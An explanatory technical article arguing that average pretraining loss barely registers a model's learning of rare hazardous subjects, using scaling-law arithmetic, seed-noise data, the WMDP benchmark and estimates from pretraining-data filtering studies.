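# Why average pretraining loss is a weak signal for narrow dangerous capabilities

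## Pretraining loss, scaling laws and narrow dangerous capabilities

Pretraining loss is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. In pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of words of web pages, papers, books and computer code, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it predicts each next piece of text a little better. Training it to act as a chatbot or an agent comes afterwards. The loss is a single average over all the pretraining text. It falls smoothly as models grow, and developers often treat it as a rough gauge of how capable a model will be.

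People who worry about catastrophic misuse want to know whether a model has narrow dangerous capabilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. Text on such subjects makes up a very small part of the training mixture, so whether a model learns it has little effect on the average loss. The loss may still be useful as a warning sign, because dangerous skills may depend on the same general ability that it tracks.

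### What the loss measures

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The cross-entropy loss for that prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the training text. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls toward zero.

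A model predicting the last three words of "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" might give "100" a probability of 0.5, "degrees" 0.8 and "Celsius" 0.25. If each word is one token, the loss on each is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. The three losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39 nats, which add up to 2.30, or an average of 0.77 nats per token. Pretraining loss is the same average over trillions of tokens.

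A per-token average depends on how a model's tokenizer splits text, since longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions. To compare models that split text differently, researchers convert the loss to bits per byte. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the 2.30 nats in the example are 3.32 bits. The three words and the spaces before them take up 20 bytes, which gives 0.17 bits per byte. Real text is harder to predict than this example. Magic's *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining*, a post from a company that trains its own models, reports between 0.62 and 0.71 bits per byte for four leading open-weight models on mathematics problems.

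Those problems were held-out text, which developers keep out of training so that a model can't score well by memorising it. The distinction between held-out and training text matters less in a run that never repeats a document, because every batch is new to the model when the loss on it is computed.

### The scaling law

The best-known formula for the loss comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

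$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the floor: the loss of an ideal predictor, which equals the entropy of the text itself. Some writers would have finished the sentence above with "212 degrees Fahrenheit", and no model can know in advance which kind of writer it has in front of it. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The third is the penalty for training on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps, and it shrinks as $D$ grows.

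The floor has a theoretical basis in the entropy of the next token given its context. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out the exact identity: cross-entropy loss equals this entropy plus the average divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. More parameters and data can reduce only the divergence.

Later work corrected the constants in the original paper but kept the form of the equation. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their fit gives $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tried three interpretations of the models' parameter counts,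 which differ by as much as 15.2%. The choice barely affected the constants or the practical rule people take from the formula, which is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter.

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a run, is roughly $6ND$, or about 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. With the corrected constants, the size term is 0.081 nats and the data term is 0.075. Adding the floor of 1.817 gives a loss of about 1.97, so the floor makes up over nine tenths of the loss. Training a model ten times larger on ten times more text would take a hundred times the compute and lower the loss to about 1.89.

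A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than a tenth of a nat. The gain in ability may still be large, because the part of the loss above the floor, which is the only part training can reduce, falls by more than half. But average loss differs little between large models, and the argument about narrow capabilities depends on how small a rare subject's contribution to the loss is compared with those differences.

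If developers divide compute sensibly between model size and data, the excess loss over the floor falls as a power law in compute. With these constants, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the excess. The figures depend on the mixture of text used for the fit. A different mixture has a different floor, as does each subject within a mixture.

### Why developers trust the average

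Large training runs are expensive and developers usually get one attempt, so being able to forecast the loss from cheap experiments is very useful. A team trains a series of small pilot models, fits a curve with a floor, an amplitude and an exponent to their losses, and extends it to the planned budget. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends holding back some of the pilot scales to check the fit, and shows that the uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the distance from the pilots.

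Marin, a project that trains models in the open, pre-registered a prediction of the final loss of the largest run in its Delphi suite, according to the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a smaller model in the suite. The largest run used 10²³ FLOP to train a model with 25 billion parameters. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss and used 300 times less compute than the run itself. On a loss of 2 nats, an error of 0.2% would be 0.004 nats. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) uses a different loss model, which also accounts for batch size, and predicts losses at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used to fit it.

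Some loss forecasts are less accurate. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a forecast that leaves out the floor underestimates the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model in the public Pythia family by 0.50 nats, several times what the hundredfold scale-up above would gain. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce, and those from small models unreliable. It also notes that a larger model's capabilities are often impossible to predict even when its loss is predictable. A careful team can forecast average loss very well within one training recipe and one mixture of text, but it shouldn't be as confident about which capabilities the model will have.

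Loss also lets developers compare training methods. Two teams can use the same compute and finish with different losses because one has a better architecture or better data. Effective compute measures this difference. It is the training compute that a chosen baseline method would need to match a model's performance, so it counts improvements in algorithms as well as in hardware. Magic projects that its method would match the loss of the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro with 127 times less compute. A Magic model at that loss would therefore have an effective compute 127 times its actual compute, with DeepSeek's method as the baseline. Against another open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, the multiple is 15. The multiple also depends on the text used to measure loss. Magic used mathematics, and virology papers might well give a different result. Even so, some developers' safety policies have used effective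 compute to decide when a model needs new tests, and some laws use raw training compute to decide which models are subject to extra requirements.

### Knowledge, skill and uplift

A narrow dangerous capability is knowledge or skill in one limited field that could help someone cause severe harm. Examples include reconstructing a pandemic virus from its genetic sequence, making a nerve agent outside a regulated laboratory without alerting suppliers or the police, and finding an unknown flaw in the software that runs a power grid and writing code that exploits it.

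"Capability" can mean knowledge, skill or uplift, which don't always occur together. A model has knowledge if it can recall facts, such as what a particular laboratory technique is for. It has skill if it can carry out a task, such as working out why an experiment failed, deciding what to change, and continuing through many steps without a list of options to choose from. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools available, such as a search engine.

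A model can have the knowledge without the skill, and even a model with both may give little uplift to someone who could have managed without it. Similarly, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) argues that a model that fetches hazardous information through a search tool probably adds little, because the person could have used the tool directly. Yet uplift is what developers say they are worried about. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025, explaining that it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons to people with "basic STEM backgrounds" (quoted in O'Brien et al.).

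Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts written text, so it is a more direct measure of knowledge than of skill. It is an even less direct measure of uplift, because measuring uplift requires at least an estimate of what people could do without the model.

### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the research on this subject therefore measures knowledge, and a good deal of it uses one public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It contains 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cyber operations. Specialists in each field described how an attacker would proceed and wrote questions that the attacker might run into on the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The benchmark cost over $200,000 to produce.

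Because a public list of questions about how to build weapons would itself be a hazard, the benchmark tests proxy knowledge, which is less sensitive material close to the hazardous kind. Some proxies are precursors, as research on making known pathogens more transmissible is to the design of new ones. Others are closely related topics, such as chemistry just short of hazardous, or components, such as the part of a cyberweapon that triggers it. The team removed every question that an expert flagged as sensitive and checked the rest against American export controls.

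Li and colleagues found that Yi-34B, an open model of the time, scored 75.3% on the biology questions and 49.7% on the cyber ones, compared with 25% for guessing. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

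Even as a test of knowledge, the benchmark is flawed, because a model can get some questions right without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They also gave three language models the four options without the question, and all three picked the right answer for the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.81%. Their 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained on unfiltered text, scored 73.33% on those 405 questions and 43.20% on the other 868. The wording also gave the answer away in a handful of cyber questions that *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined. For example, one question asks what a setting called "max_len" does, and the answer is that it sets a maximum length.

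A biology score in the forties could come from a model that knows a fair amount or from one that is good at multiple-choice tests. To address this, O'Brien and colleagues use one version of the test that drops the guessable questions and another that hides the options. In the second version, they compare the length-adjusted probabilities the model gives to each answer separately, which is close to measuring its loss on the answers. That removes much of the guesswork, but it still tests facts, and biological risk may also depend on whether a model can interpret images or operate tools.

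### The claim to be tested

The claim that average pretraining loss is a weak signal for narrow dangerous capabilities has two parts, one about arithmetic and one about how models learn. The arithmetic part is that if hazardous text is a tiny share of the training mixture, nobody can tell directly from the average loss whether a model has learned it.

The average might still predict such a capability indirectly if dangerous skills grow out of general ability. There is some reason to expect this. Marin uses the same forecasting process, with an extra step, to predict scores on tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), which compares 255 small models trained on between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, reports that risk behaviours tied to capability and influence increased during pretraining while adversarial ones did not. Those models used thousands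 of times less compute than Chinchilla, and a trend across a group of behaviours is much less specific than a forecast about one weapon. Still, a falling average may indicate something about danger in general, even if it can't be used to predict which danger will emerge or when.

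## How a small domain disappears in the average

The arithmetic part of the claim follows from the definition of the loss. Suppose every token of pretraining text belongs to exactly one domain, such as news, computer code or virology, and that domain $i$ contains $n_i$ of the $T$ tokens. Adding up the token losses $\ell_t$ one domain at a time gives

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\ell_t = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t \in i}\ell_t\right) = \sum_i w_i L_i$$

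where $w_i = n_i/T$ is the domain's share of the tokens and $L_i$ is its domain loss, the average over that domain's tokens alone. If training changes one domain loss by $\Delta L_i$ and leaves the others where they were, the average loss changes by

$$\Delta L = w_i \, \Delta L_i$$

A change in a domain's loss moves the average by a tenth as much if the domain has a tenth of the tokens, and by about 1/3,300 as much if it has 0.03% of them.

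### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that weapons-relevant text makes up 0.03% of the mixture. The real figure depends on what counts as weapons-relevant. Over some period of training, the model's loss on that text falls from 2.5 to 2.0 nats. This is a substantial improvement, since the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 8% to about 14%. This lowers the average loss by 0.0003 × 0.5, or 0.00015 nats.

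A change of roughly that size is realistic for a whole subject. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that leaving viral sequences out of the pretraining data raised loss on viral proteins by 0.36 to 0.44 nats per amino acid. This isn't directly comparable to nats per token of English.

Larger improvements on hazardous text would still barely change the average. A model that predicted every hazardous token with certainty would lower the average by 0.0003 × 2.5, or 0.00075 nats, and no model could do that, because hazardous text, like any other text, is partly unpredictable. The share of hazardous text in the mixture matters more. At 0.3% of the mixture, the half-nat improvement would lower the average by 0.0015 nats.

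### What the change is worth in compute

Converting 0.00015 nats into training compute gives a better idea of its size. When developers divide compute well, the number of parameters grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and the number of tokens as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$, where $C$ is training compute and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the exponents in the scaling law. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives these formulas. Putting them into the scaling law gives the exponent $\gamma$ at which the excess loss over the floor, $R$, shrinks:

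$$R = L - E = kC^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

For a small fall in loss $\delta$, the equivalent increase in compute is then

$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx \frac{\delta}{\gamma R}$$

With round values of 0.15 for $\gamma$ and 0.2 nats for $R$, lowering the loss by 0.00015 nats takes 0.5% more compute. The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted give $\gamma = 0.178$ and, for a model like Chinchilla, $R = 0.157$ nats, so the same reduction takes 0.54% more compute. With the original constants, it takes 0.43% more. In each case, the model's large improvement on hazardous text lowers the average loss about as much as extending a hundred-day training run by half a day.

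The same fall is worth more in a larger run, because there is less excess loss left to remove. At 10²⁶ FLOP the two sets of constants give 1.3% and 0.9%, and a newer fit by Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, gives 0.45%. They used an equation in which the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model, and found a best achievable loss of $1.030 + 60.894\,C^{-0.084}$. But 10²⁶ FLOP is tens of thousands of times more compute than their largest runs used, and they think it unclear whether such fits hold much beyond a tenfold extrapolation. The conversion is probably accurate to within a factor of two or three.

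### Variation between training runs

Two runs of the same training recipe finish with different losses when their random seeds differ, because the seeds determine the initial parameters and the order of the training text. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model five times with different seeds, and the final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, which is 18 times the change in the example.

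Other teams report more variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats for a 300-million-parameter model. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng et al., 2026) measures the average gap between runs during training, and *Loopback Transformer* (2026) lists final losses for pairs of runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) repeats each of 16 model designs with a second seed to estimate the noise.

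| Source | Parameters | Measure of variation | Nats | Multiple of 0.00015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50 million | Standard deviation | 0.0027 | 18 |
| Sengupta | 51 million or more | Standard deviation | 0.0036 | 24 |
| *Loopback Transformer* | 374 million | Gap between two runs | 0.0059 | 39 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | Standard deviation | 0.0082 | 55 |
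| Liu and colleagues | 124 million | Average gap, new starting parameters only | 0.0111 | 74 |

Noise of this size makes even much larger effects hard to establish. *Loopback Transformer* compares a new architecture with a standard one at 191 million parameters. The new architecture's loss was lower by 0.0047 nats with one seed and 0.0064 with another, but higher by 0.0011 with the third. The mean difference was 0.0033 nats, over twenty times the change in the example, but three pairs of runs were too few to show whether it was real. With the smallest standard deviation in the table, an experimenter would need about 2,500 runs with the hazardous text and 2,500 without it for the example's change of 0.00015 nats to reach two standard errors.

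Using the same seeds in both sets of runs would help, but probably not enough. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that changing only the starting parameters, or only the order of the text, produced nearly as much variation as changing both. A small disturbance seems to be enough to change a run's final loss, and removing some documents is a disturbance. Liu and colleagues got much closer agreement from runs that shared both seeds and differed only in settings they had matched to cancel out, but those runs still differed by 0.0018 to 0.0026 nats on average.

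All of these models are small. Repeating a large training run to measure noise is too expensive, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out, and the variation may well be lower at the frontier. The variation also depends on the text. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports significantly more variation between seeds on one web dataset than on another. But even if a frontier run's standard deviation were a tenth of the lowest in the table, it would still be larger than the change in the example.

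The choice of held-out text also adds error. Ajroldi and colleagues measured loss on 838 million held-out tokens and estimated the error from using a finite sample at 0.00063 nats, four times the change in the example. This error doesn't cancel when two companies use different held-out sets, but much of it does when a developer tests two models on the same text, because both get the same easy and hard passages.

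### Watching a single run

A developer following a single run doesn't have to account for variation between seeds, but still has to know what the loss would have been without the hazardous learning. Marin's forecast was unusually accurate, but its error of about 0.004 nats is still more than 25 times too large to detect the effect of that learning.

A sudden gain in dangerous knowledge probably wouldn't show up as a kink in the average loss curve. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on individual tokens of a fixed validation set throughout training. The loss on a typical token stayed flat, dropped over a short interval and then levelled off. These drops came at different times for different tokens, with many early in training and progressively fewer later,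 and the average over all tokens was a smooth curve. A model could learn a hazardous fact abruptly while its loss on thousands of unrelated tokens was also dropping, and the average could stay smooth.

### Why nobody can trace a change to its source

Even if a developer could measure the average without noise and found that it had fallen by exactly 0.00015 nats, they wouldn't know which domains had changed. The average is a weighted sum of the domain losses, so it gives one equation with as many unknowns as there are domains. Loss might have fallen by 0.5 nats on hazardous text, which makes up 0.03% of the mixture, or by 0.0015 nats on computer code, which makes up 10%. It might also have fallen by 0.001 nats on general web text, at 30% of the mixture, and risen by the same amount on fiction, at 15%. More runs and more held-out text would make the measurement of the average more precise,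 but they wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

For the same reason, an unchanged average doesn't show that a model's dangerous capabilities are unchanged. In practice, loss does fall on some tokens while rising on others. *Rho-1* (2024) continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical text. On held-out text, the loss fell notably on only 26% of tokens, stayed low on 51%, and rose on 12%.

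Sengupta's study has a similar problem, which statisticians call aliasing. It tested five design changes using half of the 32 possible combinations, and in that half some effects always occur together. A small measured effect could therefore be the sum of two large ones with opposite signs. Repeating the runs reduces the noise but can't separate the two effects. That would require running some of the missing combinations. For pretraining loss, the missing measurement is the loss on the hazardous domain.

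*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* found that the gains from scale were uneven across academic subjects, varieties of English and questions about AI risk. A developer who doesn't know how fast each domain improves therefore can't work backwards from the average to any one of them.

Comparisons between models trained on different mixtures are harder still, because the shares change as well as the domain losses. For small changes,

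$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i w_i\,\Delta L_i + \sum_i L_i\,\Delta w_i$$

If a developer swaps text with a loss of 2.5 nats for text with a loss of 1.5 in 1% of the mixture, the average falls by 0.01 nats even if the model gets no better at predicting anything. That is 67 times the change in the example. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers routinely use differences of about this size to choose between training methods.

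### Dilution within a document

So far the arithmetic has counted every token in a hazardous document equally. But most of a paper about making a virus more transmissible is ordinary grammar, stock phrases and background that any biology paper might contain. The decisive facts may be a few quantities and names. If they take up a fraction $q$ of the hazardous tokens, the domain loss is itself a weighted sum,

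$$L_h = q\,L_{\text{facts}} + (1-q)\,L_{\text{rest}}$$

and the weight of the facts in the average loss is only $w_h q$, where $w_h$ is the hazardous share. Suppose $q$ is 5%, which is again an illustration. The decisive tokens are then 15 in every million. If the model's loss on them falls from 5 nats to 1, its typical probability for the right token rises from under 1% to 37%. It has gone from ignorance to a fair command of the facts, and the average loss has fallen by 0.00006 nats.

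The domain loss falls by only 0.2 nats in this case. If a model learned the field's vocabulary and style but none of the facts, and improved by half a nat on the other 95% of tokens, its domain loss would fall by 0.475 nats. The half-nat fall in the example could therefore come from a model that had learned nothing dangerous.

Capabilities seem to depend on short stretches of text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from training text, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Removing individual tokens raised the loss on medical text as much as removing whole documents, and did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. They also note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from short French passages in English documents.

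Factual tokens are harder to predict than the rest, so their loss has further to fall, which partly offsets the effect of averaging. *Knowledgeable Salient Span Mask for Enhancing Language Models as Knowledge Base* (2022) tested a model that fills in blanked-out words. On one dataset, even after further pretraining, the model got 39.2% of the words that carried knowledge right, and 82.8% of the others. The illustration therefore starts the facts at a loss of 5 nats, twice the loss on the domain as a whole.

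### Where the arithmetic stops

The formula for a change in one domain assumes that the loss on other domains doesn't change, but a model that learns virology probably gets a little better at the rest of biology too. If biology makes up 1% of the mixture and its loss falls by 0.01 nats, the fall in the average grows from 0.00015 to 0.00025 nats. That is still far below the noise, and much of it now comes from harmless text. A model's loss on a hazardous subject may also fall because of what it learned elsewhere. Maiwald and colleagues found that protein models trained without viral sequences still got better at predicting the effects of viral mutations as the models grew.

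Even if a domain has little weight in the average, its loss can correlate strongly with the average loss. If the loss on hazardous text fell by half a nat over a hundredfold scale-up from Chinchilla, that text would account for less than 0.2% of the fall in the average. But the two losses would fall together, and someone who knew how they had moved in the past could use one to estimate the other.

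Even a strong correlation between loss and benchmark scores across many models is of little use for telling apart two models with almost the same loss. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, programming and mathematics. In each area, average scores had a correlation of about −0.95 with the models' loss per character on related text, such as GitHub code for the programming tests. But those models differed widely in ability, and the loss was measured on text matched to the skill being tested. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that when 1.3-billion-parameter models were trained with eight different seeds, their loss on Wikipedia text was relatively stable, while their scores on many benchmarks varied greatly.

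## How much training text carries weapons-relevant knowledge

The hazardous share of 0.03% in the worked example is roughly the size of a biology corpus divided by the size of a model's ordinary training data. The corpus accompanies the WMDP benchmark and consists of 24,453 biology papers containing the proxy knowledge that the benchmark's questions test. O'Brien and colleagues trained finished models on it for two passes, a total of 305 million tokens, so one pass is about 150 million. That is 0.028% of the 550 billion tokens of ordinary training the models had already received.

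This is a comparison of sizes, not a measured share, because the 550 billion tokens may include only some of those papers and certainly include other writing on the same subjects. The ratio also falls to 0.005% when counted in documents instead of tokens, because the papers are more than five times as long as the average document in that study.

To estimate the share of hazardous text in a corpus properly, researchers define what counts as hazardous, discard most of the corpus with a fast keyword search, run a classifier on the rest, ask experts to check a sample, and convert documents to tokens. Because hazardous text is so rare, a small error at any step can be larger than the share itself.

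### Choosing a definition

A broad definition of weapons-relevant knowledge is easy to apply but counts a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested ways of keeping biology out of a model trained on Wikipedia. One filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, while a stricter one also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Either filter could be a reasonable precaution, but both remove far more than knowledge of weapons.

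A narrow definition of hazardous text can exclude most of a corpus that specialists assembled to represent the hazard. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) scored each sentence in the WMDP biology papers by whether its meaning was closer to that of sentences with manipulation keywords or sentences with clinical keywords. They set the cut-off at the hazard level of a set of 2,000 questions written from the papers. With that cut-off, 40.5% of the corpus counted as hazardous, which would reduce the 0.028% to about 0.011%.

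Audits of "harmful" web text usually don't measure weapons-relevant knowledge. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to pick out about 50,000 potentially harmful pages from a million random web pages. Two experts labelled 491 pages, with good agreement, and the team used these to test a more precise prompt. They report that 2.1% to 4.1% of web text is toxic, and that another 3.4% to 10.6% discusses harmful subjects without promoting them. Their categories are hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm, with none for weapons of mass destruction. The distinction between discussing a harm and promoting it also doesn't work well for weapons, since a methods section may be more useful to an attacker than a call for violence. Developers' filters can have the same gap. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)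 describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

### Keywords and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built a blocklist of terms related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract specialised terms from 15,231 of the WMDP papers, then asked it whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. They kept 6,178 terms that appeared disproportionately in the hazardous papers compared with general biology. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two of these terms.

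The second stage was a small text classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It scored each chunk of a flagged document between 0 and 1, and rejected the whole document if any chunk scored above a cut-off. For the main experiments, the team chose a cut-off of 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the annealing text. Annealing is a short final phase of pretraining on a higher-quality mixture, and here it made up 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. An appendix describes another filter with a cut-off of 0.5, and gives the share it removed from the main pretraining text as well.

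| Phase | Filter | Share of documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Blocklist alone | 8.42% |
| Pretraining | Blocklist, then classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 | 0.94% |
| Annealing | Blocklist alone | 9.36% |
| Annealing | Blocklist, then classifier with a cut-off of 0.0105 | 4.96% |
| Annealing | Blocklist, then classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 | 2.02% |

The blocklist figures are best read as upper bounds on the amount of English text with weapons-relevant knowledge. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and the list contains many ordinary biology terms. A random sample includes "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine". A newspaper article about Covid vaccines could easily contain two of these.

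On a set of labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of those with proxy knowledge, and 44% of the documents it flagged contained proxy knowledge. But over a third of the test documents contained proxy knowledge, far more than in ordinary web text, so the classifier's training data gives a better idea of how the blocklist performs on the web. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, and it labelled 8,538 of them, or 11.4%, as containing proxy knowledge. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the pretraining text, so if those documents were typical, about 0.96% of the pretraining text contains proxy knowledge.

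That is very close to the classifier's 0.94%, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the classifier learned partly from the same labels. Still, about 1% of documents is a much better estimate of the amount of proxy text than 8%. It probably overestimates the amount of hazardous text, since proxy knowledge is only close to hazardous knowledge.

### From documents to tokens

The average pretraining document in the study had about 1,200 tokens, and the average WMDP paper about 6,200. The flagged 0.94% of documents would contain 0.94% of the tokens if they were of average length, and nearly 5% if they were as long as the papers. The true share is probably in between, because long documents have more chances to contain two blocklisted terms or one high-scoring chunk, but many of the flagged documents must have been ordinary web pages.

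However, most tokens in a flagged document may be harmless. Rathi and Radford give the example of an article about growing plants in water, where only a passage about foodborne illness counts as medical. To label individual tokens, they found those that strongly activated medical features inside an existing language model, and extended each label to neighbouring tokens to cover whole phrases. They then trained a classifier that needs less compute and reads the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to virology or to computer security. Counting weapons-related tokens in a similar way would give a more useful estimate of the hazardous share than any count of documents, but it would need reliable labels to start from.

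If relevant text made up 1% of tokens, the half-nat improvement in the worked example would lower the average loss by 0.005 nats instead of 0.00015, which is about as much as small training runs vary. At 8%, the average would fall by 0.04 nats, which would be fairly easy to detect, but nearly all of that text would be ordinary biology and medicine.

### The base-rate problem

Even a good classifier greatly overstates the share of something rare. Its recall, $r$, is the fraction of hazardous documents it catches, and its false-positive rate, $\phi$, is the fraction of harmless documents it flags by mistake. If the true share is $s$, the share it reports is

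$$f = rs + \phi(1-s)$$

Suppose 0.03% of documents are hazardous, and a classifier has 95% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate. In a million documents, it catches 285 of the 300 hazardous ones but also flags about 5,000 harmless ones. The estimated hazardous share is therefore about 0.53%, nearly 18 times the true figure, and only about 5% of the flagged documents are hazardous.

A researcher who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true share:

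$$s = \frac{f-\phi}{r-\phi}$$

But the estimated true share is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, $\phi$. With the same reported share, a $\phi$ of 0.4% gives an estimate of 0.14%, while a $\phi$ of 0.53% gives one slightly below zero. Measuring $\phi$ to within a hundredth of a percentage point would take about half a million labelled harmless documents.

Checking a sample of the flagged documents takes much less work. If experts read 1,000 of them, they would expect to find about 54 hazardous ones. They could then estimate the true share with a relative standard error of about 13%, if they know the classifier's recall.

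Recall is harder to establish. The classifier in the example misses 15 hazardous documents per million, too few to find by reading unflagged documents at random. Researchers instead test a classifier on documents they already know to be hazardous and assume that other hazardous documents are similar. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had no labelled documents to test their classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they had a language model write harmful ones by answering WMDP questions and harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. Their best classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96 out of 1. But adding it as a second stage made their filter for real training data less effective, and they suggest that real documents may differ from the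 synthetic ones.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of the base-rate problem. The researchers scored documents from Dolma 3, an open training corpus, with a general classifier for harmful text. The classifier put 4.7% of documents in its three highest levels and 1.0% in the highest, "severe". Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, relabelled 975 of the "severe" documents and rated only 2.7% of them severe and 61% benign. The classifier's typical mistakes included flagging safety data sheets, source code and pages showing who owns a web domain.

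Multiplying the two figures gives 0.027% of documents. This category covers severe harm of every kind, so the resemblance to 0.03% is a coincidence. The estimate also leaves out severe documents that the classifier scored too low. When the team had 1,000 documents from the next two levels relabelled, three were severe. Those levels contain 3.7% of all documents, so if the sample was representative, these misses would add another 0.011%, raising the estimate by about 40%. The relabelling didn't cover the 95% of documents with even lower scores. If one in 10,000 of them were severe, that would add about another 0.01%.

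### Corpora with subject labels

Newer corpora could make better estimates possible. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a collection of 24 trillion tokens of web text labeled with subject codes like those libraries use. The codes have three levels, with up to 1,000 subjects at the finest. These subjects are still coarse, so a paper on making a pathogen more transmissible would share its code with a lot of harmless microbiology. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) regrouped codes of this kind for research into disciplines such as chemistry, medicine and military science.

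The codes would help experts decide where to look. Suppose that 90% of the hazardous text is in subjects that make up 3% of the corpus. The hazardous share within those subjects would be 0.9%, compared with 0.03% across the whole corpus. With the same error rates as before, about 63% of the documents the classifier flagged there would be hazardous. The false-positive rate would probably rise, though, because hazardous and harmless text in the same field share vocabulary and concepts, as Lee and colleagues point out. Experts could still read many more documents from the relevant subjects than from the rest, and weight the results by the size of each subject.

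For some purposes, searching the training data directly is more useful than estimating what share of it is hazardous. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a searchable index of the training data for the open model Apertus, motivated partly by concern about a book with instructions for making chemical weapons, which was freely available online and has probably ended up in training data. A search can establish whether such a book is present, even though one book is too small a part of trillions of tokens to noticeably affect an estimate of the hazardous share.

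Large developers could make these estimates for their own data, but Chen and colleagues don't report what share they removed. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" but didn't give a share either.

### Why a single figure can mislead

The share of hazardous text can change during training. In the study by O'Brien and colleagues, academic papers made up 23% of the annealing mixture and Wikipedia another 7%. The team included extra scientific text so that the unfiltered model would do well on the WMDP biology questions. The stricter classifier flagged documents more than twice as often in annealing as in the main phase. But annealing was only a tenth as long, so if documents in the two phases are comparable, including it raises the overall share only from 0.94% to about 1.04%, which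 obscures the concentration at the end of training.

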